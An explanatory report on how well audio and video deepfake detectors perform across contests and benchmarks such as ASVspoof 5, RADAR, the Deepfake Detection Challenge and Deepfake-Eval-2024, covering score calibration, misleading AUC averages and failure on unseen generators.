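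Seven of the 16 attacks in the test were adversarial, meaning the organisers had altered the fakes further to mislead a detector, a verification system or both. These samples generally raised error rates. Foundation models greatly narrowed the difference in error rates between adversarial and ordinary fakes but did not quite remove it.

ASVspoof 5 also made it harder to define a fake. Some audio codecs use a neural network to rebuild the sound, which can leave traces in a genuine recording much like those of a voice generator. Wang and colleagues think neural noise reduction may do the same. The contest counted a recording as fake only if it came from text-to-speech or voice conversion, but a detector that recognises neural processing in general would also flag a real customer whose phone uses neural noise reduction.

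### An old generator that was hard to catch

In the closed condition, the hardest attack to detect came from an old unit-selection system, which splices together pieces of recorded speech. The easiest came from two modern systems that can clone a voice from a short sample, the technology that has caused most of the recent alarm.

A likely explanation is that all eight attacks in the closed training set came from neural text-to-speech systems. A detector trained on them can learn the traces that neural networks leave in a sound wave, but spliced speech has few such traces because it consists of real recordings. Its faults are at the joins, and the training set had no examples of those. The recordings that teams used to check their detectors included one spliced system, but evidently this was not enough.

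With foundation models in the open condition, the old system was among the easiest to detect, and a newer voice-cloning system was the hardest. Spliced speech was therefore difficult for the closed detectors because they had learned to recognise too narrow a range of fakes, not because it is inherently hard to detect.

A generator's age and how natural it sounds are therefore poor guides to how easily a detector will catch it. Listeners would probably find the spliced voice the least convincing of the three. A company that updates its detector by training it only on the latest generators could also stop catching older ones, which are still available.

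### Scores on the wrong scale

The best open entry accepted every recording because its scores did not suit the organisers' fixed threshold. The organisers derived that threshold by assuming that 5% of recordings are fake and that accepting a fake costs ten times as much as rejecting a genuine recording. They measured the cost of a detector's errors as

cost = β × (share of genuine recordings rejected) + (share of fakes accepted)

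where β compares the two kinds of error:

β = (1 × 0.95) / (10 × 0.05) = 1.9

A detector that accepts everything rejects no genuine recordings and accepts all the fakes, so its cost is 1.

The organisers also assumed that each score is a log-likelihood ratio, the logarithm of how many times more probable the recording would be if it were genuine than if it were fake. A score of 0 favours neither, and a negative score points to a fake. Given the assumed error penalties and base rate, accepting recordings that score above −log β, or about −0.64, minimises the expected penalty. The threshold is below zero because most recordings are assumed to be genuine, but the high penalty for missing a fake keeps it from being lower.

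The winning team's detector produced scores between 0 and 1, apparently estimates of the probability that a recording was genuine. The fixed threshold was −0.64, so every recording would pass, even one with a score of 0.01. The cost at that threshold was therefore 1.0, whereas at the ideal threshold it would have been 0.075.

Wang and colleagues showed that a single formula repairs most of the damage. If y is the original score, the new score is

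log(y / (1 − y))

This turns 0.9 into about 2.2 and 0.1 into about −2.2, so the second recording now fails. The fixed threshold of −0.64 corresponds to an original score of about 0.34. Because the formula keeps the recordings in the same order, it doesn't change the EER.

Of the 34 entries in the open condition, 14 failed in the same way, with a cost of exactly 1.0 at the fixed threshold, no better than accepting everything. The official ranking used each entry's ideal threshold, and the organisers encouraged but did not require properly scaled scores, so teams had little reason to submit them. The third-placed team did so anyway, fitting its scores to log-likelihood ratios by logistic regression, a standard statistical method. Its cost was 0.094 at the ideal threshold and 0.138 at the fixed one. An operator who had to use a detector without adjusting it would have found that entry far more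 useful than the winner.

A detector whose scores are on the wrong scale is a much smaller problem than one that can't tell real speech from fake, and an operator with some labelled recordings can usually correct the scores. The correction works only while new recordings resemble the labelled ones. In the 2021 deepfake task, scores for genuine speech shifted when the speech came from a new source, and no formula chosen beforehand would have corrected for the shift.

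### Other contests and newer tests

ASVspoof has had rival contests since 2022, when the first Audio Deep Synthesis Detection challenge (ADD) tested detectors on poor-quality fakes and on recordings in which only part of the speech was fake. According to Liu and colleagues, detectors were unreliable against poor-quality and unfamiliar fakes, and especially against partly fake recordings. Noise and distortion can hide the traces that detectors depend on, so even a poor-sounding fake can be hard to detect.

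ASVspoof 5 was still the latest edition of its series in April 2026, when Wang and colleagues published their full evaluation of it in a journal. Several smaller contests have followed it, including one described in the *WildSpoof Challenge Evaluation Plan* (2025) and one for Arabic, ArabicNLP's *ArA-DF 2026* (2026).

RADAR, the most informative of the newer contests, tested detectors on more than 100,000 recordings in English, Mandarin, Japanese and Vietnamese, with regional varieties of the first two. Luong, Liu and colleagues added music, echoes, compression and other effects to imitate what happens to audio online (*RADAR Challenge 2026*, 2026). The fakes came from ten text-to-speech systems, five of them commercial. The best of the 22 teams had an EER of 5.10%.

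The reference detector in RADAR had an EER of 42.6%, not far from the 50% that guessing would give. It combined wav2vec 2.0 with an established type of classifier, and its developers had trained it on the 2019 ASVspoof data. Detectors of this kind had produced the greatly improved results on the 2021 recordings. The languages, generators and added effects all changed at once, so we can't tell which raised the error rate most. But a buyer who installed such a detector in 2022 and never updated it would have had little protection against the fakes in this test.

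The 5.10% also depends partly on factors other than skill. About half the genuine recordings came from Common Voice, a public collection that many teams had probably used for training, as Luong and colleagues note. For the commercial generators, the organisers used the companies' stock voices rather than clones of particular people. Results in the development phase were also an unreliable guide to the final ranking. One team ranked tenth in that phase, with an EER of 16.03%, and third in the final test, with 8.04%.

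Commercial detectors have meanwhile almost solved the ASVspoof 5 test. Selvarajan, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Neural Defend ARCAS 290M*, cite a public leaderboard on which four companies' products have EERs between 0.38% and 0.79% on this test. Their own company's detector reached 0.14%. Unlike the contest winner, it also worked at its built-in threshold, where it made 521 errors on 680,774 recordings. The main reservation is that the test has been public for two years, so developers can study it and collect similar training data to a greater extent than contestants could in 2024.

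The detector wrongly flagged 219 of 138,688 genuine recordings, or about 0.16%. At those error rates, in the earlier example of a million calls, 100 of them fake, it would catch practically all the fakes but also raise about 1,580 false alarms. About 1 alarm in 17 would be correct, compared with 1 in 267 for the contest winner at its ideal threshold.

That calculation assumes that customers sound like the volunteers in ASVspoof 5. In the 2026 ImageCLEF contest, one team's detector caught every fake made by other participants but also flagged as fake 11.25% of the genuine recordings the organisers had held back, according to *Multi-Backbone Self-Supervised Ensembles for Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026). At that rate, the same million calls would produce more than 112,000 false alarms.

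## Do tests on faces and video show the same pattern?

Face detectors, like speech detectors, make few errors on the collection that supplied their training data and far more on others. The problem first appeared with physical spoofing, in which an impostor shows a face-recognition camera a printed photograph, a video on a screen or a mask.

### Photographs, screens and masks

Early detectors looked for blinking, the texture of printed paper, or a face and background moving together, as they do in a photograph held up by hand. The first public competition, in 2011, tested six teams on printed photographs, and three made no errors. The second, in 2013, added photographs and videos shown on phone and tablet screens, and two of the eight teams made no errors.

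In the same year, Tiago de Freitas Pereira and colleagues trained several detectors on one standard collection and tested them on another. Both collections contained printed photographs and replayed videos, but the people, cameras and lighting differed. The average of the false acceptance and false rejection rates was close to 50% or higher, so the detectors did no better than guessing. By 2018 the best neural networks had reduced the error to about 28% on the same two collections, still far too high for a bank or a border gate.

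A 2017 competition tested the detection of fake faces on phone cameras, changing the conditions one at a time and then together. The best team's average error was about 10% when the lighting, the phone and the printer or screen were all new to the detector. Researchers paid less attention to masks, partly because they are expensive to make. The first public collection of mask attacks, from 2013, covered only 17 people.

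The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs a more independent test, because it does not share its test images with developers. In 2023 it published results for 82 algorithms from 45 developers on nine types of physical attack. Some developers' algorithms caught two or three types, but none caught all nine. NIST tested only software that works with ordinary camera images, so its results do not apply to phones that also measure depth or use infrared light.

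Detectors for physical spoofing look for signs of paper, a screen or a mask, while deepfake detectors look for traces of the program that made the image. Research on deepfake video therefore developed largely separately, with its own datasets.

### Face swaps in 2019 and 2020

FaceForensics++, released in 2019, contains 1,000 genuine videos and 4,000 fakes that its creators made from them with four methods. Their best detector, a neural network called Xception, was about 99% accurate on uncompressed video and 81% accurate on heavily compressed video. Researchers still commonly train detectors on this collection.

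Facebook, now Meta, built a much larger dataset for its Deepfake Detection Challenge, which drew more than 2,000 participants. *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* describes 128,154 clips, of which 104,500 are fake. Facebook hired actors who agreed to the manipulation and filmed them indoors and outdoors in ordinary light. Most of the fakes were autoencoder face swaps, the most common kind online at the time, and Facebook deliberately included some crude ones.

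During the contest, teams could test their detectors on 4,000 unpublished clips that Facebook had produced. Several detectors scored above 82%, according to Fortune (2020). Facebook then ran the entries on 10,000 hidden videos, half of them fake. Half of the hidden videos, including both genuine and fake ones, came from the internet. Meta's *Deepfake Detection Challenge Results* (2020) confirms that the best accuracy was 65.18%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

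The order of the teams also changed. The winner had ranked fourth on the earlier clips, and the next four had ranked 37th, 6th, 10th and 17th, according to the Deepfake Detection Challenge website. A buyer who chose a detector by its score on Facebook's own footage would probably have missed the one that did best on the later clips.

The accuracy figure may understate how well the detectors could separate real videos from fakes. *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* reports an AUC of 0.734 on the internet videos, where guessing would give 0.5. If accuracy on Facebook's own footage had stayed at 82%, the overall 65% would imply about 48% on the internet videos. Detectors that rank videos fairly well but classify them no better than chance probably have a badly set threshold, as many speech detectors did in ASVspoof 5.

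### Fakes collected from the internet

The challenge had shown that footage made for a test is a poor substitute for what people encounter online. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) presents a test built entirely from material in circulation. Most of it came through TrueMedia.org, a non-profit service where people could submit suspicious posts or files for checking. Journalists and fact-checkers used the service from April 2024, and the general public from September. The test also includes posts that users of the social network X had flagged as possibly manipulated.

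The collection has 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images. It comes from 88 websites and includes 52 languages, though almost 79% of it is in English. Chandra and colleagues kept only images and videos with realistic human faces.

A team of seven labelled each item by looking for its original source, consulting fact-checkers and examining it for signs of manipulation. They left out anything they could not settle. Audio was particularly hard to label because a skilled human impressionist can sound as odd as a machine. When no source settled whether a recording was real, the team labelled it fake only if it sounded artificial and at least two commercial detectors also classified it as fake. Fakes that those detectors missed were therefore less likely to enter the test, which makes audio detectors look better than they are.

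The way people submitted material has the opposite effect. Someone had found each item suspicious, including the genuine ones, so the collection contains few of the ordinary photographs and videos that detectors would find easy. About 61% of the images are fake, a far higher share than on any social network. The results therefore measure performance on doubtful cases, and an operator who screens every upload would see different error rates.

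### What a 50% fall in AUC means

Chandra and colleagues ran three openly available detectors for each type of media, without further training. They report that AUC fell by 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images, compared with results on the developers' original test datasets. These falls are relative to the original AUC, so a 48% fall would take a detector from 1.00 to 0.52.

A relative fall in AUC is easy to misread, because a detector that guesses still has an AUC of 0.5. A fall of 48% sounds as if the detector had kept about half its ability, but from a perfect score it leaves almost nothing. It is more informative to ask how much of the detector's advantage over guessing has gone:

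share of advantage lost = (old AUC − new AUC) / (old AUC − 0.5)

The table applies both calculations to the average of the three detectors for each type of media.

| | Original tests | Deepfake-Eval-2024 | Relative fall in AUC | Advantage over guessing lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 0.93 | 0.55 | 41% | 89% |
| Audio | 1.00 | 0.51 | 48% | 97% |
| Images | 0.97 | 0.54 | 45% | 92% |

The detailed results match the stated drops for audio and images, but they show a 41% drop for video instead of the stated 50%. The difference hardly matters, because the video detectors lost about nine-tenths of their advantage either way.

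All three audio detectors had an AUC of at least 0.99 on the 2019 ASVspoof data. On Deepfake-Eval-2024, their equal error rates (EERs) were 43%, 48% and 55%. The ASVspoof organisers had used one of the three, RawNet2, as a reference detector, and it had already done badly on their later tests.

### Fine-tuned detectors, commercial detectors and analysts

Chandra and colleagues then fine-tuned the open detectors, training them further on 60% of the collection and testing them on the rest. They also tried 22 commercial detectors from seven companies, in the versions available in December 2024. To save money, they ran all 22 on a sample first, then only the best three for each type of media on the whole collection.

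| | Best open detector as released | Best open detector after fine-tuning | Best commercial detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 60% | 75% | 78% |
| Audio | 48% | 86% | 89% |
| Images | 63% | 69% | 82% |

These accuracies depend on the mix of genuine and fake items. A detector that called every image fake would be right 61% of the time. The open image detector with 63% accuracy called almost every image fake, and still did so after fine-tuning.

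Fine-tuning nearly closed the gap with commercial products for video and audio. Chandra and colleagues suggest that the companies' advantage may lie mainly in their training data. But the fine-tuning material came from the same websites and the same year as the test material. The improvement therefore shows how quickly a detector can adapt once someone has collected and labelled current fakes, but it doesn't show how well the detector would do on next year's fakes.

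The best commercial image detector caught 71% of the fakes, and 99% of the images it flagged were fake. Given the numbers of genuine and fake images in the test, it must have flagged roughly 1% of the genuine ones. If only one image in a thousand were fake and the error rates stayed the same, about 1 in 15 flagged images would be fake.

Chandra and colleagues estimate that human forensic analysts are at least 90% accurate, better than every detector they tested. They based this on how often labellers agreed, not on a direct measure of accuracy. The leader of the labelling team rechecked about a tenth of the items and disagreed with the original label on 6.6% of videos, 7.9% of audio recordings and 9% of images. Most disagreements were over whether an item was too uncertain to label. In each medium, one labeller chose "real" and the other "fake" for at most 2.1% of the rechecked items.

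Two analysts can make the same mistake, so their agreement does not establish that they were accurate. The analysts could also search for the original source and read fact-checkers' reports, while the detectors had only the file. The comparison is useful to a newsroom deciding whether to employ an investigator, but it does not show that people are better at seeing or hearing the flaws in a fake.

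### A simple detector does better

Later work shows that the original results for open image detectors were too pessimistic. *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection* (Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung, 2025) re-examines the detector that had called almost every image fake. In that detector, a large network already trained to recognise the contents of images turns each picture into a list of numbers, and a single added layer uses those numbers to classify the picture as real or fake.

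Castaneda and colleagues tried several networks, trained all the layers of each instead of only the added one, and adjusted the learning rate. Accuracy on the test images rose from 63% to 81%, one point below the best commercial detector, with an AUC of 0.89. The earlier low score therefore came largely from how Chandra and colleagues had trained the detector rather than from its design.

The retuned detector could also catch more than 30% of the fakes without flagging any genuine image. Castaneda and colleagues suggest that a company could use it at that setting to remove some fakes without human review. However, the test had only about 300 genuine images, and a detector that wrongly flags 1% of genuine images would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 300.

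### Old detectors, new video

Laboratory collections have also become more varied. DF40, from 2024, contains more than 100,000 fakes made with 40 methods, ten times as many methods as FaceForensics++. The methods include face swaps, diffusion models and reenactment, in which one person's movements control another's face. But many detectors are still trained on FaceForensics++, and tests on newer video show that it represents current fakes badly.

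Hasan and colleagues tested ten detectors on the same silent five-second clips they had shown to people. The 320 clips came from 20 genuine videos and 20 fakes from each of seven groups, all at high and low resolution. The detectors' average AUCs ranged from 0.50 to 0.72. No detector scored above 0.56 on fakes from one diffusion-based face-animation system, although viewers' averaged ratings separated those fakes from genuine clips almost perfectly.

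The test by Hasan and colleagues favoured synthesis, which limits the support it gives to their claim that the contest between synthesis and detection is uneven. The detectors dated from 2018 to 2023, and most were trained on FaceForensics++, while the fakes included some from 2024 systems. Each group had so few videos that an individual AUC could easily be wrong by 0.1 in either direction, so small differences between detectors mean little. One detector had a recall of 100% only because it called every clip fake.

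Xception, the 2019 network, did best on full-length videos, with an average AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.68 on the short clips. Hasan and colleagues think that longer videos give a detector more chances to find a flaw. But the full-length test seems to have used different numbers of videos, so length may not be the only reason for the higher score. Newer detector designs did not reliably beat Xception.

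A detector can also fail because the clue it depends on has changed. Skin changes colour very slightly with each heartbeat, and DeepFakesON-Phys, a detector from 2020, looks for this signal. Its developers reported an AUC of 0.999 on a collection of face swaps. *PulseGuard* (2026) ran the same detector on seven newer systems that generate talking faces, and measured an AUC of 0.576. This is probably because the detector had learned what a pulse looks like after a face swap, which keeps part of the signal from the underlying video, while talking-face systems produce a different signal.

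*DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) is a more current test, with 271 genuine clips and 2,420 clips of a person speaking in public made by seven video generators released between July 2025 and March 2026. The generators create the whole scene, not only the face. The nine detectors came from papers published in 2025 and 2026, but all were trained on FaceForensics++. Their AUCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.94 on a 2025 collection of face swaps and talking faces, and from 0.44 to 0.70 on the new clips.

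A figure of 0.44 means that the detector tended to score genuine clips as slightly more likely to be fake than the actual fakes. The detectors that analyse movement between frames did especially badly on fakes from commercial generators. One had an AUC of 0.57 on fakes from open models and 0.35 on those from commercial ones.

Shykula and colleagues attribute much of the failure to old training data. When they retrained the best detector on clips from a single recent generator, its average AUC rose from 0.76 to 0.82 in one case, barely changed in another and fell to 0.72 in a third. Training on current fakes can therefore help, but a small sample from one generator is not enough.

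More varied training has helped in tests with damaged images. *Robust Deepfake Detection, NTIRE 2026 Challenge* describes a contest in which 337 participants had to detect fakes in unfamiliar images with many kinds of degradation. One entry, described in *Robust Deepfake Detection* (2026), had an AUC of 0.75 in development when trained on a single type of collection, and 0.93 when trained on several. It reached 0.87 on the public test set, but only about 0.70 under the heaviest combinations of damage.

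### Why an average AUC flatters detectors

Researchers often test a face detector on several collections, calculate an AUC for each and report the average. In *When AUC Misleads*, Nguyen, Radoi and colleagues (2026) argue that the average hides an important failure, because a real operator receives material from many sources mixed together.

Suppose a detector gives all the genuine videos in a collection one suspicion score and all the fakes another. The two collections below are the same size, and half the videos in each are fake.

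| | Score of genuine videos | Score of fakes | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection A | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.00 |
| Collection B | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.00 |
| Both together | 0.2 or 0.6 | 0.4 or 0.8 | 0.75 |

The average AUC is a perfect 1.00. But when the operator mixes the collections, the fakes from A look less suspicious than the genuine videos from B, so a quarter of all fake-genuine pairs are in the wrong order. A threshold of 0.5 would pass everything in A and flag everything in B, for an accuracy of 50%.

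Nguyen and colleagues propose a measure that combines the average AUC with the distance between the scores of genuine and fake samples. A detector rates higher if it keeps the two sets of scores far apart, which leaves more room for scores to shift between sources.

Pooling the collections would not reveal every problem with a threshold. *A Sanity Check for Multi-In-Domain Face Forgery Detection in the Real World* (2025) gives the example of a detector that scores all genuine samples at 0.8 and all fakes at 0.9. Its AUC is perfect, but at the usual threshold of 0.5 it labels every sample fake. *Beyond Frame-Level Accuracy* (2026) reports a milder case in practice, in which a video detector tested on an unfamiliar collection kept part of its ability to rank fakes above genuine videos, but its accuracy at 0.5 fell sharply.

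Speech researchers saw the same shift in 2021, when detectors gave higher suspicion scores to genuine recordings from new sources. The shift showed up in the ASVspoof results because the organisers pooled all the sources before calculating the error rate. Averaging separate error rates for each source would have hidden much of it.

### Where faces and speech differ

Speech researchers test detectors in their recurring contest, against mostly unseen generators, while face researchers have depended more on public collections that remain in use for years. According to *Rethinking Cross-Domain Evaluation for Face Forgery Detection* (2026), the face field still relies heavily on AUC within a single collection and has no agreed measure of performance across collections. A high published score for a face detector is therefore weaker evidence than a good result in a recent speech contest.

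In Deepfake-Eval-2024, machines detected fake speech better than fake images, mostly because of how the detectors were trained and the data labelled. After fine-tuning, the best audio detector had an AUC of 0.92 and the best image detector 0.73. Castaneda and colleagues later raised the image figure to 0.89 through better training alone, and the benchmark's labelling method favoured audio detectors.

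In both fields, the fakes that deceive people are not always the ones that deceive detectors, so each may catch some that the other misses. The spliced voice in ASVspoof 5 probably sounded crude but was the hardest for some detectors. In the experiment by Shykula and colleagues, viewers recognised only 25% of one generator's clips as fake, about the rate at which they called genuine clips fake. Three of the detectors still had AUCs of about 0.80 to 0.84 on those clips.

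The closest comparison between speech and video is of detectors trained on 2019 data and tested on 2026 fakes. The reference detector in the RADAR speech contest had an EER of 42.6%, and the nine video detectors trained on FaceForensics++ had EERs between 36% and 56% on the clips from Shykula and colleagues. The speech detector and several of the video detectors used large pre-trained models that did not exist in 2019, so a modern design did not make up for training on old fakes.

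## Do detectors catch fakes from generators they were not trained on?

A detector in use will meet generators that did not exist when its developers trained it. A forward test comes closest to this situation, because researchers train a detector on generators released up to a certain date and test it on later ones. Contests such as ASVspoof also test detectors on unseen generators, but these need not be newer than the ones used in training. For example, one of the unseen systems in ASVspoof 5 was an old one that splices recordings. *Generalized Design Choices for Deepfake Detectors* (2025) therefore recommends ordering generators by release date.

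### Forward tests on images

Most forward tests so far have used images of all kinds, not only faces. *AI-GenBench* (Pellegrini, Cozzolino and colleagues, 2025) sorts 36 image generators from 2017 to 2024 by release date into nine groups of four. A developer trains a detector on the first group and tests it on the second, then adds the second group to the training data and tests on the third, and so on. The main score is the average AUC on the next group, whose generators are new to the detector.

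An earlier forward test, *Online Detection of AI-Generated Images* (2023), used 14 generators. As the detector trained on more of them, it became better at recognising images from generators it had not yet seen, although its threshold needed adjusting. According to Pellegrini and colleagues, the same study found a large drop in performance whenever a generator with a very different design appeared. They argue that related generators leave similar traces, so a detector can recognise a new member of a family it knows. If they are right, whether detectors keep up depends much more on how often new families appear than on how often old families produce new generators.

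### Near-chance results on future fakes

Fontana, Diko and colleagues (2025) reached a much more pessimistic conclusion in *Revisiting Deepfake Detection*. They arranged six public collections of images and video by date, from face swaps released in 2018 to synthetic pictures released in 2024. They then simulated 80 months of updates, training the detector each month on a small batch of samples, mostly from the newest collections. Whenever a new collection appeared, they measured the detector's average AUC on the collections already released and on those still to come. They tried eight ways of updating the detector and four networks small enough to run on a phone, and simulated 618 configurations in all.

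The best detector had an average AUC of 0.915 on collections it had already been trained on. On future collections, the averages in the main results were all between 0.47 and 0.57, close to chance. Detectors that stayed accurate on old fakes were no better than the others at detecting future ones.

Fontana and colleagues conclude that each generator leaves a unique signature that does not transfer to other generators, so no detector can recognise future fakes without further training. They call this the Non-Universal Deepfake Distribution Hypothesis. They also estimate how quickly a detector's ability fades:

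AUC = 0.5 + 0.094 × 0.54^k

The 0.094 is the largest advantage over guessing that any configuration had on the next collection. The 0.54 is the average share of that advantage remaining one collection later, and k is the number of further steps. When k is 3, the formula gives an AUC of 0.515.

The formula is less precise than it looks. Most configurations had almost no advantage over guessing to begin with, so 0.54 is an average of ratios between numbers close to zero, which can vary widely. A step is also just the next collection in the list, which might have appeared a few months or two years later.

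A more serious problem is that the first four collections contain faces, while the last two, COCOFake and CIFAKE, contain everyday scenes and objects. Testing a detector trained on faces on those two therefore changed the subjects and the genuine photographs as well as the generators.

The last step in the sequence tests whether detectors learn each generator's signature. COCOFake includes images from Stable Diffusion 1.4, a popular image generator, and all the fakes in CIFAKE come from that same version. If detectors had learned its signature, those trained on COCOFake should have caught many of the fakes in CIFAKE. But no configuration had an AUC above 0.594 on the next collection at this or any other step. CIFAKE's images are tiny, which may have erased the signature, but a new generator cannot be the reason for the failure.

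The networks were also weak. Even after full training on all six collections, one of the four had an AUC of only 0.73, though the best reached 0.96. Larger detectors have done much better on recent images. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) reports an average AUC of 0.934 for one detector on 14 generators released after December 2024, and between 0.825 and 0.888 for four others trained on the same data. The researchers chose the final version of each detector using a collection released that month, so the 14 generators could not have influenced the choice. The training data may still include some of them, so this is only partly a forward test.

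These results suggest that some detection ability transfers between generators, but a fixed detector does seem to become less able to catch newer fakes. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (2026) tested three specialised detectors and three general AI models that can interpret images. The test set had 10,866 AI-generated images from social media posts dated 2023 to 2025, matched by an equal number of authentic ones for each year. All six systems caught a smaller share of the AI-generated images over time, while their false alarm rates stayed fairly stable. False alarms would probably have risen if the authentic images had changed rather than the AI-generated ones.

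### Contest winners on older fakes

If detectors fail mainly because generators have improved, a recent detector should easily catch old fakes. Wang and colleagues provide a test. They invited the teams behind the five best open entries in ASVspoof 5 to run the same systems on other collections, and four agreed. Each collection supplied 3,000 genuine and 3,000 fake recordings. One collection, In-the-Wild, contains real and fake recordings of 58 politicians and celebrities from social networks and video sites. The table gives the equal error rates (EERs), rounded to one decimal place.

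| Collection | T36 | T27 | T23 | T43 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 5 | 3.4% | 3.3% | 4.2% | 4.3% |
| ASVspoof 2015 | 10.8% | 10.4% | 12.3% | 10.6% |
| ASVspoof 2019, synthetic speech | 16.3% | 17.3% | 16.7% | 26.6% |
| ASVspoof 2021, telephone | 15.7% | 18.7% | 13.1% | 25.6% |
| ASVspoof 2021, deepfake | 11.6% | 10.6% | 14.9% | 14.2% |
| In-the-Wild | 14.7% | 13.4% | 10.2% | 6.9% |

All four detectors had an equal error rate (EER) above 10% on fakes from 2015, when synthetic speech was far cruder. Their EERs on the 2019 fakes were 16% to 27%, although the winner of the 2019 contest had reached 0.22% on that year's test. The four detectors also did worse on the 2019 fakes than on material collected from the internet.

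These failures probably occurred because each detector learned whatever separated genuine from fake recordings in its own training data, and those differences vary between collections. Improvements in generators after the detectors were finished cannot explain the failures. The genuine speech may be part of the problem, since ASVspoof 5 used volunteers recording at home and the earlier contests used studio recordings.

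### Harder fakes or different fakes

Müller, Evans and colleagues (2024), in *Harder or Different?*, devised a way to separate the two explanations. Let E(A→B) be the EER of a detector trained on collection A and tested on collection B. When a detector moves from an old collection to a new one, its EER rises by

E(old→new) − E(old→old) = [E(new→new) − E(old→old)] + [E(old→new) − E(new→new)]

The first bracket measures hardness and is large if the new fakes are hard to detect even with a detector trained on examples of them. The second measures difference and is large if a detector trained on the new collection detects the new fakes well but one trained on the old collection does not.

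Müller and colleagues trained four types of detector on the 2019 ASVspoof data after removing the silence at the start and end of each recording. The table gives the results, in percentage points, for a detector based on wav2vec 2.0.

| Test material | Rise in EER | Hardness | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 recordings cut to a quarter of a second | 23.1 | 11.8 | 11.2 |
| 2021 telephone recordings | 11.8 | 0.6 | 11.2 |
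| 2021 deepfake recordings | 14.2 | 0.1 | 14.0 |
| In-the-Wild | 30.3 | 0.1 | 30.2 |

The first row is a check on the method, since shorter recordings contain less evidence and should be harder to judge. In the last two rows, which cover new fakes, difference accounts for almost all of the rise. The other three detectors gave the same result, with hardness between −6.4 and 1.7 points on those two collections. A negative value means that the new fakes were easier to detect than the 2019 ones when the detector had training examples of both.

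"Hardness" here means only how difficult fakes are to detect after a detector has trained on the same generators, because Müller and colleagues split each collection at random into training and test parts. A fake would count as easy if it had one faint but consistent trace, or if a detector could recognise it only by a shortcut in the recordings. The experiment therefore shows that detectors could have caught the newer fakes after training on examples, but not that those fakes have as many flaws as older ones. A bank that has no examples yet is equally exposed whichever explanation is right, but the remedy depends on the explanation. Müller and colleagues argue that larger networks alone may not help much, because the problem is what the detector has learned to look for.

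### Changing the training data

Wang and colleagues also varied the training data while keeping the detector design the same. They trained a detector based on wav2vec 2.0 on the training sets of three ASVspoof contests, separately and in combination, and tested each version on 14 collections. The table gives the average of the 14 EERs and the EER for all recordings pooled.

| Training data | Average EER | Pooled EER |
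|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 20.32% | 25.95% |
| 2019 | 17.04% | 21.84% |
| ASVspoof 5 | 11.74% | 15.20% |
| 2015 and 2019 | 17.10% | 23.15% |
| 2015 and ASVspoof 5 | 11.03% | 12.65% |
| 2019 and ASVspoof 5 | 11.52% | 13.85% |
| All three | 11.74% | 14.09% |

Training on ASVspoof 5 made the largest difference, perhaps because its recordings are more varied and its fakes newer. Adding the oldest data to it helped more than adding the 2019 data, and training on all three sets worked slightly worse than leaving out the 2019 data. Even with the best combination, the EER ranged from 1.55% on one collection to 25.88% on another.

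A good contest result was also a poor guide to performance elsewhere. Trained only on ASVspoof 5, this detector had an EER of 10.55% on the contest's test, far worse than the four leading entries, but 2.50% on In-the-Wild, better than all four.

Selvarajan and colleagues cite studies in which detectors trained on the 2019 ASVspoof data had EERs of roughly 19% to 39% on newer collections. One of these, SpeechFake, contains speech from about 40 generation tools. A detector trained on SpeechFake had an EER of 3.54% on its test set, while the same design trained on the 2019 data had an EER of 23.78%. The design could detect the newer fakes once it was trained on similar ones. Newer data is not always enough, though. On ML-ITW, a collection of social media recordings, replacing the 2019 data with a more recent training set lowered another detector's EER from 49.40% to 27.65%, which is still very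 high.

One recent experiment fits the view that detectors have particular trouble with newer generators. In *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis*, Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on Mandarin speech from three modern voice-cloning systems. Its equal error rate (EER) was 0.83% on new speakers imitated by the same three systems, but 24.84% on speech from eight other recent systems. On the two ASVspoof collections from 2021, the EER was only 3.48% and 4.59%, even though the speech in them is English.

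Here the detector worked on older fakes in another language but not on recent ones. The test of the eight recent systems had only 326 clips, so its EER could easily be off by seven percentage points. Many of the clips came from systems available only as demonstrations, and developers tend to choose their best output for demonstrations.

### The large speech detectors of 2026

Speech detectors released in 2026 have much lower error rates than older ones when tested across many collections. The Amphion Team's *Teffic-Audio* (2026) describes a detector with 590 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. Speech-DF-Arena, a public leaderboard, uses 14 test sets, and when all their recordings are pooled the detector's EER is about 1.45%. On the same sets, an older open detector that combines wav2vec 2.0 with an established classifier has a pooled EER of 19.6%, and RawNet2, the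 old ASVspoof reference detector, has 46.0%.

The Amphion Team reported this result for its own detector, and most of the test sets were not entirely new to the detector. It was trained on the official training parts of many of the same benchmarks. The test parts often contain different generators, but the speakers, recording conditions or preparation methods may be similar. The best evidence comes from In-the-Wild and SONAR, the two test collections with no counterpart in the training data. The detector's EER was 1.32% on In-the-Wild and 0.25% on SONAR, compared with 11.2% and 46.1% for the older open detector. Some of the generators in these two collections may still appear elsewhere in the training data, and developers can check their designs against public tests as often as they like.

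The Amphion Team also measured how much each part of the training contributed. Merging the collections and sampling from them at random gave a pooled EER of 7.16%. Giving each generator and each source of genuine speech equal weight lowered it to 6.46%, and adding more genuine speech lowered it to 5.44%. Distorting the training recordings with noise, echoes, compression and gaps like those on a poor internet call produced the largest improvement, to 1.45%.

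Most of that last improvement may have little to do with new generators. On ASVspoof 5, the EER fell from 13.6% to 1.4%, but on In-the-Wild it barely changed. The distortions included compression with EnCodec, a neural-network codec that the ASVspoof 5 organisers had also applied to part of their test. Contestants had found those recordings the hardest, so the distortions prepared the detector unusually well for that test. They may also help on real telephone lines, where compression is common.

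ARCAS, made by Neural Defend, had the lowest EER among commercial detectors on ASVspoof 5. Selvarajan and colleagues, who work at the company, tested one fixed version of it on ten public benchmarks. They describe the tests in detail but not the training data, so outsiders cannot tell which generators were new to ARCAS. Some outside evidence comes from Podonos, a leaderboard with private answers, where ARCAS ranked first of 28 systems with 99.93% accuracy on recent voice clones.

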